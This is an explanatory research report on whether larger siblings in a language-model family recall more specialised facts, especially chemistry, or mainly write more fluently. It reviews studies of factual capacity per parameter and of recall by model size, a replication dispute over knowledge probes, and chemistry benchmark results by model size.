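# Do Larger Language Models in a Family Know More, or Only Write Better? Evidence, Evaluation Methods and Uplift to Non-Experts

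## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. The companies that build such models usually release several at once, from small ones that run on a phone to large ones that need a data centre. Buyers expect more from the large ones, which may be right more often on specialised subjects such as chemistry, or may mainly write more convincing answers. The difference matters to people who choose a model for technical work, and to those who must judge how far a model could help an untrained person do something that normally takes training.

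A first-year chemistry course might ask for the pH of 0.10 M acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. (Lower pH means more acidic, and each whole step is a factor of ten in hydrogen-ion concentration.) Suppose one answer is only "About 2.9." Another is three tidy paragraphs long. It explains that acids release hydrogen ions in water, reasons that a 0.10 M acid must give 0.10 M of hydrogen ions, takes the logarithm to get a pH of 1.0, and ends with a reminder to wear gloves.

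The long answer is wrong. Its method suits hydrochloric acid, which breaks up completely in water, and acetic acid mostly stays whole. The University of Wisconsin's chemistry text *M15Q5* gives the ionisation constant of acetic acid, K<sub>a</sub>, as 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. If x is the concentration of hydrogen ions, then

x² / (0.10 − x) = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵

and x comes to about 0.0013 M. Only 1.3% of the acid has ionised, and the pH is −log₁₀(0.0013), or about 2.9. The polished answer overstates the hydrogen-ion concentration some 75 times. A reader without chemistry has no way to see this and may well prefer it.

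Real models produce answers of this sort. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) shows two replies to a question about machine-learning methods, one from ChatGPT and one from a model trained to imitate it. Both open with an overview, list some differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's reply is mostly correct, while the imitator's is wrong throughout but sounds just as authoritative.

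### Families, parameters and post-training

A model family is a set of models of different sizes, called siblings, that one developer built in the same generation with similar data and methods. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes these numbers gradually until the model predicts text well, and their final values hold whatever the model has learned. An early example of a family is GPT-2, which OpenAI released during 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). A current example is Gemma 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists models of 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters, and a fifth whose size takes two numbers to describe.

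That fifth model is a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or a fragment of one). A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called "experts", and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The mixture-of-experts models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family have 128 experts and use eight per token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model has 26 billion parameters in total, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token.

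Whether a mixture's size is taken as its total or its active parameter count can reverse a comparison. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a dense model of 8 billion parameters and a mixture with 32 billion in total and 3 billion active. The mixture is four times as large as the dense model by total count but less than half as large by active count. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides one way to compare a mixture with dense models. The study trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. For a Qwen3.5 mixture with 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, the probe's error was 0.044. The trend among dense models of that family predicts an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion, so the mixture resembled a dense model somewhat smaller than its total size. One result from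 one model is not enough to establish a conversion rate, but total count looks like the better rough guide.

Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and answer in a certain style. For the largest Qwen3 models, the Qwen Team first rewarded correct solutions to problems whose answers a program could verify. Later, for open-ended requests, it used scores from a reward model trained on human preferences, with the stated aim of improving helpfulness, engagement and style. This preference score needs no reference answer, so in principle it can rise even if the chemistry in the model's answers doesn't change. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting style as a mix of polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases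 and a very regular structure.

### Accuracy, fluency and uplift

Domain accuracy is how often a model's statements or results in a specialised field are correct, judged by a standard that does not depend on their wording. Fluency is how well an answer reads, whether or not it is true. It includes grammar, coherence, structure, professional tone and apparent confidence.

An evaluator can test knowledge and fluent writing separately. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) did this with rare English words, in a study of how models change when users compress them to fit on home computers. It asked models to write sentences containing each word and, separately, to define it. One compressed model used "dirge", a mournful song, in every sentence it was asked to write, including "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". When asked to define the word, it said "dirge" was probably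 a misspelling of "dire". The sentence about Europe is grammatical and even lively, so it would pass a test of grammar alone, although it misuses the word.

Domain accuracy covers at least three abilities, and the acetic acid question requires two of them. The first is recall of facts, here that acetic acid is weak and that its constant is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The second is multi-step calculation or reasoning, here setting up the equilibrium, solving for x and knowing when a shortcut is safe. Students usually treat 0.10 − x as 0.10, which is safe while x stays below about 5% of the starting concentration. For 0.50 M bisulfate, *M15Q5* shows that the shortcut puts x at 15% of the starting concentration, so the solver has to use the full quadratic equation. Misremembering the constant by a factor of ten moves the pH of acetic acid by about half a unit, whereas wrongly assuming complete ionisation moves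 it by nearly two.

Somebody who mixes the solution and gets a meter reading of 3.4 needs practical judgement to work out why. A tenfold dilution error would produce roughly that reading, and so would a badly calibrated meter. Deciding which to check first takes a sense of how laboratory work tends to go wrong, and there is no answer key for that decision.

Size may affect these abilities differently. A model can recall a fact unaided only if the fact is stored in its parameters, and each additional fact takes up more capacity. A method of calculation needs less capacity because the same procedure works for thousands of acids, and a small model that has learned it might compensate for its size by writing out more steps. Developers can also train factual knowledge and methods separately. The Qwen Team trained its models on over 30 trillion tokens for language and general world knowledge, then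 on about 5 trillion more with a larger share of science, code and reasoning. The effect of size on practical judgement is the hardest to predict, because people probably write down less of that judgement than they do constants and worked problems.

Uplift concerns the person at the keyboard. It is the gain in a person's success at a task from using a model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have:

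uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other tools)

This report is mainly concerned with non-experts, meaning people without professional training in the field of the task, whom some studies call novices. Uplift subtracts the success rate they would reach with alternative tools. A student with the Wisconsin text open can find the right pH without any model, so even a model that never errs on such questions adds little. When an evaluator compares two models in a family against the same alternative tools, that rate cancels, and the extra uplift from the larger model is its users' success rate minus that of the smaller model's users.

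### Why siblings make an imperfect experiment

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ only in parameter count. The Pythia suite, a set of research models, comes close. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, because all of them were trained on identical data by the same procedure. These models are small by current standards. To study larger ones, researchers mostly rely on the families that developers release. For instance, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) groups its models by family and size to estimate the effect of scale while architecture, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and training data mixture stay fixed.

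In many families, the models differ in more than size, for example in how much text they were trained on. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 14 trillion tokens for the model with 27 billion parameters, 12 trillion for the 12-billion model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion and 2 trillion for the 1-billion. The largest model has 27 times the parameters of the smallest and was trained on seven times as many tokens. For some other families, the published amounts are vague. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) points out that Meta reports "up to" 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2, and that published papers can leave it unclear whether small models were trained on the whole dataset used for the flagship. Architecture may differ too. The 12-billion Gemma 4 model uses a different design from its siblings to process images and sound.

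In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The Qwen Team put its flagship models through four stages of post-training, but trained six smaller models to match the outputs of the 32-billion or 235-billion-parameter model, which took about a tenth of the computing. Google DeepMind used distillation for every size of Gemma 3. A distilled model learns its teacher's style, but only training experiments can show how much of the teacher's knowledge it also learns.

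These confounds bias the accuracy gap in opposite directions, and we can't assume that they cancel. The gap overstates the effect of parameter count if the small model was trained on less text. It may understate that effect if the small model learned from the large one, because it might have done worse on its own. Better-matched pairs exist, but they differ in other ways. The two models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* were trained on the same mix of text and the same 10.5 trillion tokens, but one is dense and the other is a mixture-of-experts model, and their learning rates were chosen separately.

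How a model is run also affects its results. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 can answer immediately or reason at length in writing first, so a fair comparison has to give the larger and smaller models in a family the same allowance for reasoning. People who run models at home often have a compressed copy, and Singh and colleagues note that one popular tool downloads such a copy by default. On a short test, two models' scores can also differ by chance alone.

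The sizes of closed models, which people can use but not download, are missing, so product labels such as "mini" and "pro" have to stand in for them. For example, Google DeepMind's table of human ratings for Gemma 4 gives parameter counts for the open models but a dash for Claude Fable 5, the top closed model. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tries to estimate the missing sizes by testing how well a model continues famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. He reports that his estimates reproduce developers' own product rankings, which is some reassurance that the labels track size. However, the method yields only lower bounds, and it assumes that larger models memorise more, so using its estimates to show that larger models remember more facts would be circular.

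Sibling comparisons are still useful. They are weak evidence about the effect of parameter count alone, but much better evidence about what a person gets by choosing the larger product over the smaller one, which is what matters for uplift.

### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

Larger models in a family might gain accuracy, only fluency, or both at different rates. Three kinds of measurement help distinguish these possibilities. Checkable answers are ones a marker can score without judging prose, such as a number, an option letter or a molecular structure. Preference ratings record which of two answers a person, or another language model acting as an AI judge, picks as better overall. Non-experts' results show whether people using the model complete a task.

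| Hypothesis | Checkable answers | Preference ratings | Non-experts' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Larger siblings score higher | Larger siblings win with raters who can check the content; other raters see little difference | Better, wherever wrong answers were what held people back |
| Fluency only | Scores stay level | Larger siblings win, but the lead shrinks once raters check facts or a correction removes the effect of style | Little change, or worse if smooth prose hides errors |
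| Both, at different rates | Scores rise, perhaps more for recall than for calculation or the reverse | Larger siblings win by a margin that is a poor guide to the gain in accuracy | Better by an amount that test scores alone do not predict |

A raw preference for the larger model is consistent with all three hypotheses in the table, so it can't distinguish between them on its own. Questions with checkable answers best separate the fluency-only hypothesis from the other two, but they test recall and calculation far better than practical judgement. Non-experts' results are the most relevant evidence and the hardest to interpret, because a clearer explanation of the same correct fact can help a beginner use it. Non-experts could therefore improve somewhat even if the larger model is no more accurate.

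Almost any pattern of results will fit the both-at-different-rates hypothesis unless the rates are given as numbers. An invented example shows why the numbers matter. Suppose that a small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and that its clumsy writing lets users spot 10 of the 40 errors and look up the right answers. They finish with 70 correct. Its larger sibling answers 70 correctly, but writes so well that users spot none of its 30 errors. Users still finish with 70 correct, even though the model's accuracy has risen by ten percentage points.

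## What extra parameters store: theory and measurements of factual capacity

The main theoretical reason to expect a larger model in a family to know more is that it can store more facts that can't be derived, such as the year a particular journal began. Researchers have tested this idea by training small models on invented facts until they could store no more, and by asking released models of many sizes about real facts.

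### How many bits a parameter holds

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and a fact takes more bits to specify when it has more possible values. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this principle to build training text whose information content they could calculate. They gave each invented person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, picked at random from fixed lists. The list of birth dates had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 entries, so specifying one takes log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. A major, picked from 100, takes 6.6 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to another kind of network and gives a total of about 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name.

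Allen-Zhu and Li turned these records into short biographies with varied wording and trained models of many sizes on them, using up to 20 million people. They then used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored. The result was close to 2 bits per parameter regardless of the model's depth or width, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds at most 16 billion bits, and one with 70 billion holds at most 140 billion. The smaller model would have room for about 340 million of the invented biographies, and the larger for about 2.9 billion.

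The rate drops quickly when conditions get worse, as Allen-Zhu and Li's other experiments show:

| Set-up | Bits of useful fact per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 |
| 1,000 times, then compression to 8 bits per parameter | 2 |
| 1,000 times, then compression to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 |
| 1,000 times, mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts | about 1.5 |
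| 100 times, with seven parts of junk text to one of useful text | about 0.05 |

The junk in the last row is text full of details the model will never need, and it cuts the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, like the site name on a web page, reduces the loss to a factor of two. Specialised chemistry is a small part of general web text, so much of it is probably nearer the bottom of this table than the top.

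Released models store far less than two bits of knowledge per parameter, because most facts appear too rarely in their training data and are mixed with too much other text. This leaves room for a 70-billion-parameter model to know more about textbook subjects than a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. At the full two bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold everything in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge together. The two-bit rate is therefore a ceiling, and a poor guide to how much a particular 8-billion-parameter model has learned.

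Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure using random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a trained model can reduce the information needed to reproduce it only by having stored some of it. If a data set contains 10 million bits and the model needs only 4 million bits of extra information to reproduce it exactly, the model holds the other 6 million. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the data set, the stored amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These models had between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 70 billion parameters means extrapolating to one about 10,000 times larger than the largest tested.

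Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, reported a third, much lower measurement of about 0.785 bits per parameter, using two-layer models trained to attach random labels to short inputs. The models in the three studies were trained differently and to store different things, so the spread is not surprising, but it means that no single constant applies to every model.

If an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family had equivalent training, they store the same amount per parameter, and whatever that amount is, the larger model has 8.75 times the capacity. Unequal training changes that ratio. The smallest Gemma 3 model trained on far fewer tokens than the largest, so its training data probably repeated each rare fact less often. By Allen-Zhu and Li's results, it would then store less per parameter as well as having fewer parameters.

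### Why rules and good grammar need less room

A model can learn a rule instead of memorising a long list of facts. Song and Ye trained their small models on half of a table of division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and tested them on the other half. With the prime number 113, the full table has 12,656 entries. Memorising the training half would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at Song and Ye's rate. The smallest models that mastered the training half had slightly fewer parameters than that and also got the unseen half right, so they had found a way to calculate the answers.

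Morris and colleagues saw a related change in models trained on ordinary text. The models memorised particular passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on still more text, they memorised less of each passage and got better at patterns that recur across many passages.

Grammar and professional tone are patterns of this sort. Every sentence in the training text illustrates subject-verb agreement, whereas perhaps a few dozen documents give the solubility of an obscure salt. In the best-known demonstration, TinyStories (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained very small models on stories that used only words a small child would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote several paragraphs of fluent narrative in nearly perfect grammar. Because the vocabulary was so simple, the experiment doesn't show how large a model must be to write like a chemist.

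More recent evidence on technical register comes from *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which asked 38 models to list scholarly references in a standard citation format. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references that a program could separate and check, of which only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with a different year each time. Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These models had learned the format of a citation, with author, year, title and journal in the right order, but could not yet fill it in reliably.

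This is good evidence that form can come before fact. It is weaker evidence that style stops improving at some small size, since Smith and colleagues graded citations and not prose. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, divides a model's parameters into one share for facts, one for procedures such as reasoning, and one for language, and argues that better training can shrink the last two but not the first. He assumes this division and does not measure the shares. (This is Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, a different researcher from the co-author of the capacity experiments.)

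### How recall depends on size and on the topic

Capacity experiments use invented people because researchers can count the bits. Real facts differ enormously in how often people write about them, and the rare ones are where models fail. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) did early work on this "long tail". They found that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention its subject. According to Li's summary of their results, accuracy on rare facts within the BLOOM family of open models also rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.98. (R² is the share of the variation in results that a fitted formula accounts for, from 0 to 1.)

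Smith and colleagues combined model size and topic rarity in one formula. They asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service looked up every reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Correct fields raised the reference's score and contradicted fields lowered it. This score was multiplied by a second score for relevance to the topic, giving a quality score from 0 to 1. Human reviewers agreed with the service on 94.4% of the references they checked, and the service never classified an invented work as real. Because one author co-founded the company that runs the service, the other four carried out this check.

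The formula is

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the parameter count, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For 16 dense models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, the best fit has a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19, with P in billions.

The reasoning behind this shape starts with superposition, the sharing of internal directions among facts. A network has far fewer independent directions than facts to encode, so facts have to share them, and reading one out also picks up traces of the others. With N directions, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√N. A model recalls a fact when the fact's signal, which grows with its frequency in training, is stronger than the noise from other facts. More parameters lower the noise, and more text on the topic raises the signal. Smith and colleagues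 say this account motivates the formula but does not prove it.

For a topic with 100,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.17 at 8 billion parameters and 0.46 at 70 billion. With only 10,000 works, quality at 70 billion parameters falls to 0.35. Near the middle of the curve, a straight line is easier to use, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 0.22 to quality and each tenfold increase in the number of works adding about 0.08. Having a tenth as many works therefore lowers quality by about 0.08, and making up that loss takes about 10^(0.08/0.22), or 2.3, times as many parameters.

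The figure of 2.3 combines a slope from the Llama family alone with one from all four families. The coefficients of the full formula give 10^(0.46/1.48), or about 2.0, so "roughly twice the parameters" is as precise as the data allow. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters makes up for a topic having between 400 and 1,000 times less literature, a large gain for anyone asking about obscure topics.

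One test of the formula is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters that was not used to fit it. The formula predicts scores of 0.91 on climate change, a common topic, and 0.56 on rural school dropout, a rare one. The model scored 0.90 and 0.43, so the prediction was very close for the common topic but too high for the rare one. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rare topic would need about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give closer to 33 trillion, and both are far beyond the size of any model tested so far.

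Across all 384 combinations of the 16 models and 24 topics, R² is 0.60. Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation and the amount of literature for another 18%. Within single families, the fit of average quality to size has an R² of 0.74 to 0.94. These values are weaker evidence than they look because each fit uses few models (six for Llama, four for Gemma, and three each for Mistral and Qwen). With three points, R² averages 0.5 even when the variables are unrelated. Two of the Llama models are also the same size, because one is a retrained copy of the 405-billion-parameter model. The nearly equal slopes of three families, 0.218, 0.224 and 0.238, are more persuasive. Qwen's slope is steeper, at 0.366, mainly because its smallest model recalled almost nothing.

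The test also let the models list any references on a topic. A model that can recall ten famous papers can therefore score as well as one that can recall a thousand, so the test understates how much more a large model stores about popular subjects. Smith and colleagues found that the papers Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion, a sign that the larger model's recall extended further into lesser-known work. Part of the apparent effect of rarity may come from rare topics having fewer right answers. A model asked about climate change can be right with any ten of a million works, but only 32 works exist on rural school dropout.

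Quality depends on training as well as size. Two models with the same number of parameters but different training differed in quality by as much as 0.23, about what a tenfold increase in size would add. A smaller model from one developer could therefore easily recall more than a larger model from another.

### Questions that reasoning cannot answer

Li avoided the problem of self-chosen answers by asking fixed questions. The 1,400 questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, ask for facts such as the founding year of a museum or the subfield of a little-known computer scientist. Li left out anything a model could derive by rule, such as the systematic names of chemical elements. After removing 89 defective questions, Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with an R² of 0.91.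 On that trend, a 70-billion-parameter model would score about 15 points higher than an 8-billion-parameter one.

A tenfold increase in parameters helps most on questions in the middle tiers. It adds only about 7 points on the easiest questions, because most models already answer those correctly. It adds nearly 30 points in the fourth tier and about 2 in the seventh, where almost every model fails. A larger model in a family may therefore look no better than a smaller one on common knowledge or extremely obscure facts and still be far better on facts of intermediate difficulty, so the size of the measured gap depends partly on how hard the questions are.

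Li's way of choosing questions favours a neat relationship with size. He assigned questions to tiers using six reference models in ascending order, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. He dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed but a weaker one got right, reasoning that it was probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Some surely were ambiguous, but others may have been sound questions on which size did not help. Five of the reference models are also among the 93 in the fit. Li shows that leaving out any one model and refitting barely changes the result, but this doesn't correct for the selection of questions.

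Scores also rise with model size on tests that don't use this filter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, the relationship has an R² of 0.90 across the ten open models for which Li found published scores. Nikolić, who measured how well models continue famous texts, reports 0.95 across 19 dense open models. Smith and colleagues found 0.79 between size and average quality across their 16 dense models. The filter therefore did not create the relationship, though it may have made Li's line too smooth or too steep.

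### An independent check on the probes

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the first version of Li's study from his published code. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. They also found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although according to the paper such scores stayed negative. A model could score below zero on a tier because Li's original scoring subtracted marks for wrong answers.

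Small models guess more, so raising their negative scores to zero made them look better and changed the slope of the line. Li had used the line to estimate the size of closed models. When Sturb and LawrenceC corrected both faults, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815.

Li replied that he had produced the work with AI agents in about four days and released it knowing it was premature. He agreed that it could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version, which is the source of the figures above, does not penalize wrong answers and reports wide ranges instead of single sizes. A model's true size can still be about three times the estimate or about a third of it.

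The dispute weakens the size estimates far more than the basic finding. Sturb and LawrenceC consider the underlying idea sound, and accuracy still rises with size under every scoring rule they and Li tried. But the remaining scatter matters when comparing models in the same family. An R² of 0.91 over a ten-thousandfold range of sizes is compatible with large differences between models of similar size, so little can be concluded from a small gap between a 27-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one.

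### Total parameters or active ones

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's set, total parameter count predicts accuracy better than active parameter count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this gap is partly an artefact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range limits how much of the variation in accuracy active count can explain. Total count had a smaller advantage when they compared typical prediction errors from the original study, which were a factor of 1.49 for total count and 1.69 for active count.

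Total parameter count is still better supported than active count as a predictor of factual capacity. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet a dense model's capacity was only 1.3 times as large. If that ratio carried over to the Gemma 4 mixture, its 26 billion total parameters could store about as many facts as a dense model with 20 billion. The truth-probe result for the Qwen3.5 mixture also supports total count.

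### Newer models reason better without storing more

If storage sets a hard limit, better training methods should not let a small model from 2026 hold many more rare facts than a model of the same size from 2023. Reasoning should still be able to improve, because a better method of solving problems can fit in the same number of parameters. Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed a "Densing Law" based on results from 29 open models, in which capability per parameter doubles roughly every three and a half months, so that ever smaller models can match a given level of performance.

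Li tested whether the Densing Law applies to factual recall by fitting accuracy to both size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the law held, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, or 15 a year. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true rise may be zero.

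Published scores on other tests show a different pattern. Among models of the same size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand a good deal of reasoning. They rose by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro, which mixes knowledge and reasoning over many subjects, and by only 0.03 on SimpleQA. The rise on GPQA Diamond probably overstates the improvement in reasoning, because developers chose which scores to publish and newer models' training data may have included some of the questions.

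In the replication, the trend for facts stayed flat when Sturb and LawrenceC adjusted for developer and model family, dropped the open reference models, and changed the treatment of negative scores. The monthly change was within 0.4 points of zero every time. The trend was also close to zero under Li's original scoring, which penalised wrong answers but not refusals. His revised scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer, so it could hide knowledge if newer models decline to answer more often.

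Sturb and LawrenceC argue that Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover recall of rare facts, so Li has shown a limit to the law but has not refuted it. They also doubt the law, because it rests on a comparison with very small in-house models and may partly reflect the growing amount of computing that developers spend on training small models. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, support the broader point that abilities grow at different rates. They analysed 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard and found that separate patterns for each skill, varying by model family, described the scores better than a single curve did.

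Reasoning at length does not make up for missing facts either, because a smaller model in the family cannot retrieve a constant it never stored. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points. Most of the gain came on moderately obscure questions, where writing about related material may help a model retrieve something it has stored. The gain disappeared in the hardest tier.

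A more expensive product does not necessarily hold more facts. OpenAI's "Pro" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only about 1 point above the ordinary versions on Li's questions, though GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points higher. Li also found that when GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got a rare fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, whereas models from different developers almost never did. The most likely explanation is that the two products share one set of parameters and Pro uses more computation on each answer. An evaluator who compares such a pair learns about reasoning effort but very little about size.

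### Which facts a larger model adds

A subject's prominence is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about it. Li sorted his questions about places and institutions by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For the most obscure subjects, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26% of the time. For the most prominent, they gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47% of the time. People often mention a famous bridge but seldom say when it opened, so the date must itself be repeated before a model learns it.

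The same pattern probably holds in chemistry. The ionisation constant of acetic acid is in nearly every introductory textbook, so even a small model has a fair chance of storing it. A well-known solvent may appear in thousands of documents that never give the property a chemist needs. A larger model in the same family could have a substantial advantage in recalling that property, even if both models describe the solvent fluently. The size of that advantage is uncertain because Smith and colleagues leave open whether their formula holds for numerical quantities and procedures, which make up much of what a chemist must recall.

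## Chemistry tests with checkable answers, by model size

Larger models in a family can store more facts, so they should do better on chemistry questions that a program can mark, and they usually do in benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that include several sizes from the same family. The gain ranges from nothing to more than 16 percentage points, depending on the kind of question and how long the models reason before answering. The newest models in these benchmarks came out in 2025, so the scores are useful for comparing sizes but are out of date as a measure of what the best models can do.

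### How a program marks a chemistry answer

Baranwal and Vyas (2026), in *ChemPro*, told every model to write its solution under one heading and only the final letter or number under another. Their marking program reads the second part and ignores the first. If the true value is y, the program accepts an answer ŷ when

|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.1 × (|y| + |ŷ|) / 2

so the two numbers have to be within about 10% of each other. Baranwal and Vyas also report a stricter score for exact matches.

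Under this rule, the short answer to the acetic acid question, "About 2.9", is marked correct. The long answer gives a pH of 1.0 and is marked wrong, because it is 1.9 below the true value and the rule allows an error of only about 0.2. It gets no credit for its tidy structure or its reminder about gloves. Writing out the steps may help a model calculate correctly, in which case its higher score reflects better accuracy.

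The tolerance is looser for some quantities than for others. A pH of 2.7 would also pass, but because pH is a logarithm, that answer overstates the hydrogen-ion concentration by nearly 60%.

A program that marks only the final answer doesn't check whether the working is sound. One example question in *ChemPro* is to find the total number of atoms in three chromium compounds. The published solution lists 6 atoms in CrO₂Cl₂, 7 in Na₂CrO₄ and 5 in CrO₅, giving a total of 18. The first compound actually has 5 atoms and the third has 6, but the total is correct because the two mistakes cancel.

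Answer keys contain mistakes too. In another example, the key gives 2.0 as the number of moles of electrons in 2 moles of fluoride ions. Each fluoride ion has ten electrons, so the correct answer to the question as worded is 20, but a model that gave it would be marked wrong. These mistakes penalise the more accurate model in a family more often, which slightly narrows the measured gap.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average by guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A rise in score from 58% to 62% therefore corresponds to a rise in k from 44% to about 49%, so guessing makes the improvement look smaller than it is.

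None of these formats tests practical judgement, such as knowing what to check first when a meter reading is wrong. Models give that kind of advice as free-form explanations, which require other marking methods.

### School chemistry

ChemPro has 4,100 questions in four tiers. The easiest tier comes from online quizzes, the next two from Indian school textbooks, and the hardest from the 2020–2024 papers of JEE Main, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The three best models in every size class scored at least 89% on both of the two easiest tiers, so these tiers barely separate good models. On the hardest tier, the best models with 7 to 10 billion parameters scored 53–62% on multiple-choice questions, and the best with about 70 billion scored 68–71%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model of undisclosed size, scored 76%.

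These ranges mix the effect of size with much else. Most of the 40 open models in the main comparison are community products, and many are merges, which combine the parameters of several retrained copies of a model. A community version of Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters scored 74%, above all the best 70-billion-parameter models. Two pairs come close to being true siblings:

| Siblings | Easy | Medium | Challenging | Difficult |
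|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3, 7 to 10 billion | 92% to 96% | 94% to 97% | 70% to 77% | 58% to 62% |
| Rombos versions of Qwen2.5, 32 to 72 billion | 96% to 97% | 99% to 99% | 81% to 83% | 69% to 71% |

The larger model in each pair did at least as well as the smaller one in every tier. The gap between the Falcon3 models was widest in the third tier. Li found a similar pattern with factual questions, where size mattered most at intermediate difficulty. The published percentages imply that the hardest tier contains about 1,500 multiple-choice questions. With that many questions, two equally good models would typically differ by a little under two points by chance. Falcon3's four-point gain on that tier is therefore probably real, but Qwen2.5's two-point gain could easily be chance.

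Baranwal and Vyas later added three dense Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They scored 13.8%, 20.1% and 24.5% on the hardest multiple-choice questions, all below the 25% expected from random guessing. The same models answered more than 80% of the easiest questions correctly, so the program was probably failing to find many of their answers to the hardest ones. Baranwal and Vyas capped each response at 8,000 or 10,000 tokens, and a Qwen3 model that reasons at length could reach the cap before writing a final letter. If so, scores may have risen with size only because the larger models finished more often.

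The examination papers are public, so some of the models may also have been trained on the questions. In tests with GPT-4o, Baranwal and Vyas found signs of possible exposure for about 8% of the questions. Larger models memorise more text, so exposure would tend to favour them even if they were no better at chemistry.

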